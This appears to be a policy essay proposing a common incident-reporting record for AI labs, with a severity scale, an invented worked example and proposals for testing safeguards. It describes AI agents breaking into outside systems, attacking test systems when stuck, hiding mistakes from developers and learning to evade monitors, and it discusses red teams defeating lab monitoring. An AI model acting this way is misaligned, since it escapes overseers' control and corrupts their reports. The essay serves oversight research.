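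These are only recommendations, and they need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposals on reporting matter more for comparing labs, but most of the press attention went to a proposed power to shut down dangerous models. That power would apply when a company refuses to act, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

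OpenAI has called for shared criteria for disclosing incidents, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not obviously the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki or the models that hid mistakes from their developers. Those cases did less damage, but they are early signs that a lab and its competitors could learn from.

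METR proposes regular assessments of the risk that labs lose control of their models, based on three questions. How misaligned do the models appear, judging by incidents inside the company? Could the company's agents do serious harm without anyone catching them? How much is AI speeding up the company's own research? As part of the first question, METR also asks whether training may have hidden evidence of worse misalignment. A lab that trains a model against its monitor could record fewer incidents only because the model has learned to avoid detection, so a common report should include whether the lab trained its model this way.

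Labs could also agree on minimum common thresholds. In a 2025 submission on US policy, METR asked the government to lead the creation of formal standards for how and when developers measure the most dangerous abilities. Labs could keep their own thresholds and still, for example, all run the same simulated network attack with the same computing budget and report whether their models passed a common threshold. This would be most useful for cyber, where the labs' own thresholds differ most. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly need to agree on the tests. Anterola and colleagues' expected-harm method could help set the common thresholds, at least in domains where someone has the data to use it.

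Labs might treat the common minimum as a maximum and drop their own stricter thresholds. They have less reason to do so if crossing the common threshold requires only a report, not a particular safeguard.

### Ten fields for a minimum record

The proposals would give more people more information, but they don't specify a record that would let an analyst compare labs' practices and outcomes. The table lists the fields such a record would need at minimum, each with a problem from the labs' recent history that it would have made easier to solve.

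| Field | What the lab records | Gap in the current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The exact version tested and how it differs from the released one | Two virology scores for Astra may differ because the testers used different versions |
| Threshold | The result that would cross it, with the date the lab wrote this down | Anthropic has no fixed result for its higher biology threshold |
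| Test | Attempts, computing budget, tools and human baseline | OpenAI did not give the number of attempts on its virology test |
| Safeguards | Each one in force, its start date and whether it was on during tests | Outsiders can't date OpenAI's training pause exactly |
| Exposure | Relevant agent runs or months of use, including at contractors, and the share monitored | Anthropic's break-in rate could be one in 47,000 or one in 120 million |
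| Incidents and near misses | Counts on a common severity scale | Google's three short intrusions count as three, and OpenAI's large breach as one |
| Detection | Who found each case, how long it took and how many planted cases the monitors caught | A lab that misses half its incidents can look twice as safe |
| Null results | Searches that found nothing and thresholds that a model approached but didn't cross | Labs seldom publish near-crossings |
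| Policy changes | Each change, its date and the reason | Anthropic's framework went through several versions in a few months |
| Verification | Who checked which fields, what they saw and who paid them | METR has not confirmed OpenAI's repairs to its internal monitoring |

The test fields overlap with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, so labs could fill in many of them from a STREAM report. The fields on exposure, incidents and detection are the larger addition. For biological weapons, these would be mostly empty because near misses are hard to recognise, so comparisons would still have to rely on tests of the model and its safeguards.

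For incidents, the record needs a severity scale that starts well below the legal definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. For agents that get out of control, a simple scale could have five levels:

- **Level 0:** The model tried to do something forbidden and failed.
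- **Level 1:** It got past a barrier but reached nothing outside the lab.
- **Level 2:** It reached an outside system without permission and did no serious damage.
- **Level 3:** It did serious damage outside the lab.
- **Level 4:** It caused a catastrophe by the law's figures, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 would be at level 2. The Hugging Face breach might be at level 2 or 3, depending on what counts as serious damage, so the labs would have to agree on that before the next case. They also need a rule for counting cases. A sensible one would be to report both the number of outside organisations affected and the number of runs involved.

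### An invented example

The record below covers April to June 2027 for an invented model, Heron 2, from an invented company, Lowfield AI. On May 15, Lowfield began giving its agents an approved way to stop when a hacking test seemed impossible. It also introduced a better monitor that day. Real labs often make changes at the same time too, which makes their effects hard to separate.

| Field | Lowfield AI's entry (invented) |
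|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Heron 2, release version, unchanged throughout the period |
| Threshold | Cyber: completes a 30-step simulated attack in at least 3 of 20 attempts. Written down on March 2 |
| Test | 1 success in 20 attempts, 100 million tokens each, command-line tools, refusals off. An expert would need about 18 hours. Threshold not crossed |
| Safeguards | Sealed test networks since February 3. Old monitor until May 14, new monitor and approved way to stop from May 15. No training against either monitor |
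| Exposure | 160,000 agent runs to May 14 and 240,000 afterwards, including those at contractors. Monitors covered all of them |
| Incidents and near misses | Level 0: 24 to May 14 and 27 afterwards. Level 1: two. Levels 2 to 4: none |
| Detection | Monitors found all the level 0 cases. Staff found one level 1 case nine days late. Of 100 planted cases each, the old monitor caught 60 and the new one 90 |
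| Null results | A search of all 400,000 transcripts found no access to outside systems. Lowfield has not repeated its biology tests |
| Policy changes | The approved way to stop, because agents had attacked the test system when they got stuck |
| Verification | An outside team sampled 500 transcripts, checked the run counts and planted the test cases. A public body paid it |

After correcting for the cases each monitor missed, the estimated rate of failed attempts fell by half after the change, from 2.5 to 1.25 per 10,000 runs. The old monitor caught 60% of planted cases, so its 24 findings suggest about 24/0.6 = 40 real attempts. The new monitor caught 90%, so its 27 findings suggest about 27/0.9 = 30. Allowing for chance in the counts and in the test of the monitors, the 95% range for the fall is about 11% to 72%. The raw counts show a smaller fall, from 1.5 to 1.1 per 10,000 runs, which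 chance could easily explain.

So the company could have decent evidence within three months that one of its changes had helped. That is far quicker than the roughly 47 lab-years on each side in the earlier calculation, because failed attempts are much more common than serious incidents.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The planted cases may have been easier to catch than real ones, and agents working on the same task aren't independent, so the true range is probably wider. The tests after May 15 may also have been easier than the earlier ones. The analysis measures failed attempts, and successful ones may not fall at the same rate. Still, a reader could raise each of these objections with Lowfield and ask for specific evidence, because the record shows how the company got its figures.

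### The same reports, but different practices

The labs should report in the same way but remain free to protect their models in different ways. Nobody can find out whether one monitor works better than another unless labs can use different monitors and all count incidents the same way.

That is a reason to be cautious about the baseline standards in California's recommendations, but not to reject them. Baselines make sense for controls that are easy to apply and work in a well-understood way. Keeping a test environment offline when it should be offline, for example, doesn't need an experiment to justify it. For newer safeguards, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning, letting the labs differ and measuring the results is more useful.

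Labs could learn even more by staggering when they adopt a safeguard. Lab A might introduce it in March and Lab B in September. Suppose that between those dates, failed break-out attempts fall from 4 to 2 per 10,000 runs at Lab A, but also fall from 6 to 5 at Lab B, which doesn't have the safeguard yet. Something else, such as better training, may be reducing them at both labs. If Lab A had followed Lab B's trend, its rate would have fallen by a sixth, to about 3.3. The safeguard's estimated effect is then the fall from 3.3 to 2, a reduction of 40% rather than 50%. Lab B's adoption of the safeguard in September provides a second test.

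Drawing lots for the order in which labs adopt a safeguard would help, because otherwise the lab with the worst problem might go first. But three labs have only six possible orders, so even a perfect result could occur by chance one time in six. Four teams inside one lab have 24 possible orders, which lowers that chance to one in 24, just under the usual 5% threshold, so a single lab is probably the best place to begin. Nobody should delay a safeguard that clearly works, but most labs can't introduce a new system everywhere on the same day anyway.

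The other design is to send one team to attack every lab's safeguards. METR's separate attempts to defeat the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this. A shared team could spend the same number of hours at each lab, with the same goals. It could then publish how long it took to get past each named lab's monitors and whether anyone noticed, while keeping its methods private. The team would get better with practice, which would be unfair to the last lab, so it should reverse the order in the next round.

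The audits that Illinois requires won't do this job. Each company will choose its own auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor known for being difficult may get fewer clients. The audits also check compliance with the law, not whether the safeguards work. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience. A single team would make better use of the few people who have both. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, and a similar fee could pay for the team without making any lab its client.

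### Objections to a common report

Publishing some details would help attackers. A safeguard's start date, for example, reveals when a lab didn't have it, and a description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. But a public record can come out a few months late, and it can give the number and severity of incidents without the methods. An outside verifier could see the withheld details. California already lets companies redact published documents for public safety or cybersecurity if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The common record could use the same rule.

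Labs might also manipulate the record. METR (2024) warned that if a developer can replace a test after a model reaches a worrying score, it may design the new test to get the result it wants. Sometimes the old test is bad, so a ban on changes would be a mistake. The lab could instead run the old and new tests on at least one model, publish both results and explain the change. Writing down the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the lab to adjust the evaluation to get the result it wants.

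Gaming the incident counts would be harder to prevent. A lab could run fewer difficult tests, as New York's surgeons avoided risky patients, but reporting exposure by type of test would reveal a sudden drop in hard ones. A lab could also classify doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so the verifier should draw its own sample of transcripts as well as checking the cases the lab counted.

Company lawyers would probably take the objection about liability most seriously. A detailed list of near misses could help anyone who later sues, and a fine of $1 million for failing to report may look small beside the damages. If so, labs that report honestly would end up paying more than labs that don't. One answer is limited protection, like the arrangement that lets pilots avoid fines when they promptly report accidental violations. The law could bar regulators from penalising a company for a level 0 or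 level 1 case that it reports on time. This protection shouldn't cover serious damage to outsiders, concealment or repeated failure to fix the same fault. California's law already exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith from its ban on misleading ones, but that doesn't protect a company from blame for the incident itself.

Trade secrets are a problem for the exposure field, because the number of agent runs could reveal how a lab spends its computing power. Reporting a range is a poor solution because a range of 100,000 to 500,000 runs, for example, leaves the incident rate uncertain by a factor of five, which is larger than the effect of most safeguards. It would be better for the verifier to see the exact number and publish the rate. Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take away notes or copies, so the verifier can see the figure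 with little risk of a leak.

A full record every quarter would also be too much for a small firm. The existing laws reasonably require only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and risk assessments. Smaller developers of very large models publish basic information and report critical incidents. A short version of the record could ask them for the model, its safeguards and any incident at level 2 or above. Their incident rates wouldn't be very informative anyway, because they have so few agent runs. For large developers, the extra cost should be moderate if the form builds on their existing reports. The three states also allow a substantially equivalent federal standard to replace some of their requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). One federal form could therefore spare companies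 several state ones, though Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

Finally, competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. An agreement to report the same safety facts is fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay products, or a private exchange of plans for future models, is much riskier because it could look like a cartel. A regulator or independent body could reduce the risk by setting the form of the report, collecting the data separately from each lab and publishing it to everyone at the same time. In a staggered trial, that body should randomly choose the order in which labs adopt the safeguard, and any lab should be free to adopt it sooner. Early adoption would weaken the experiment a little, but allowing it means that no lab has to promise its competitors to delay a safeguard.
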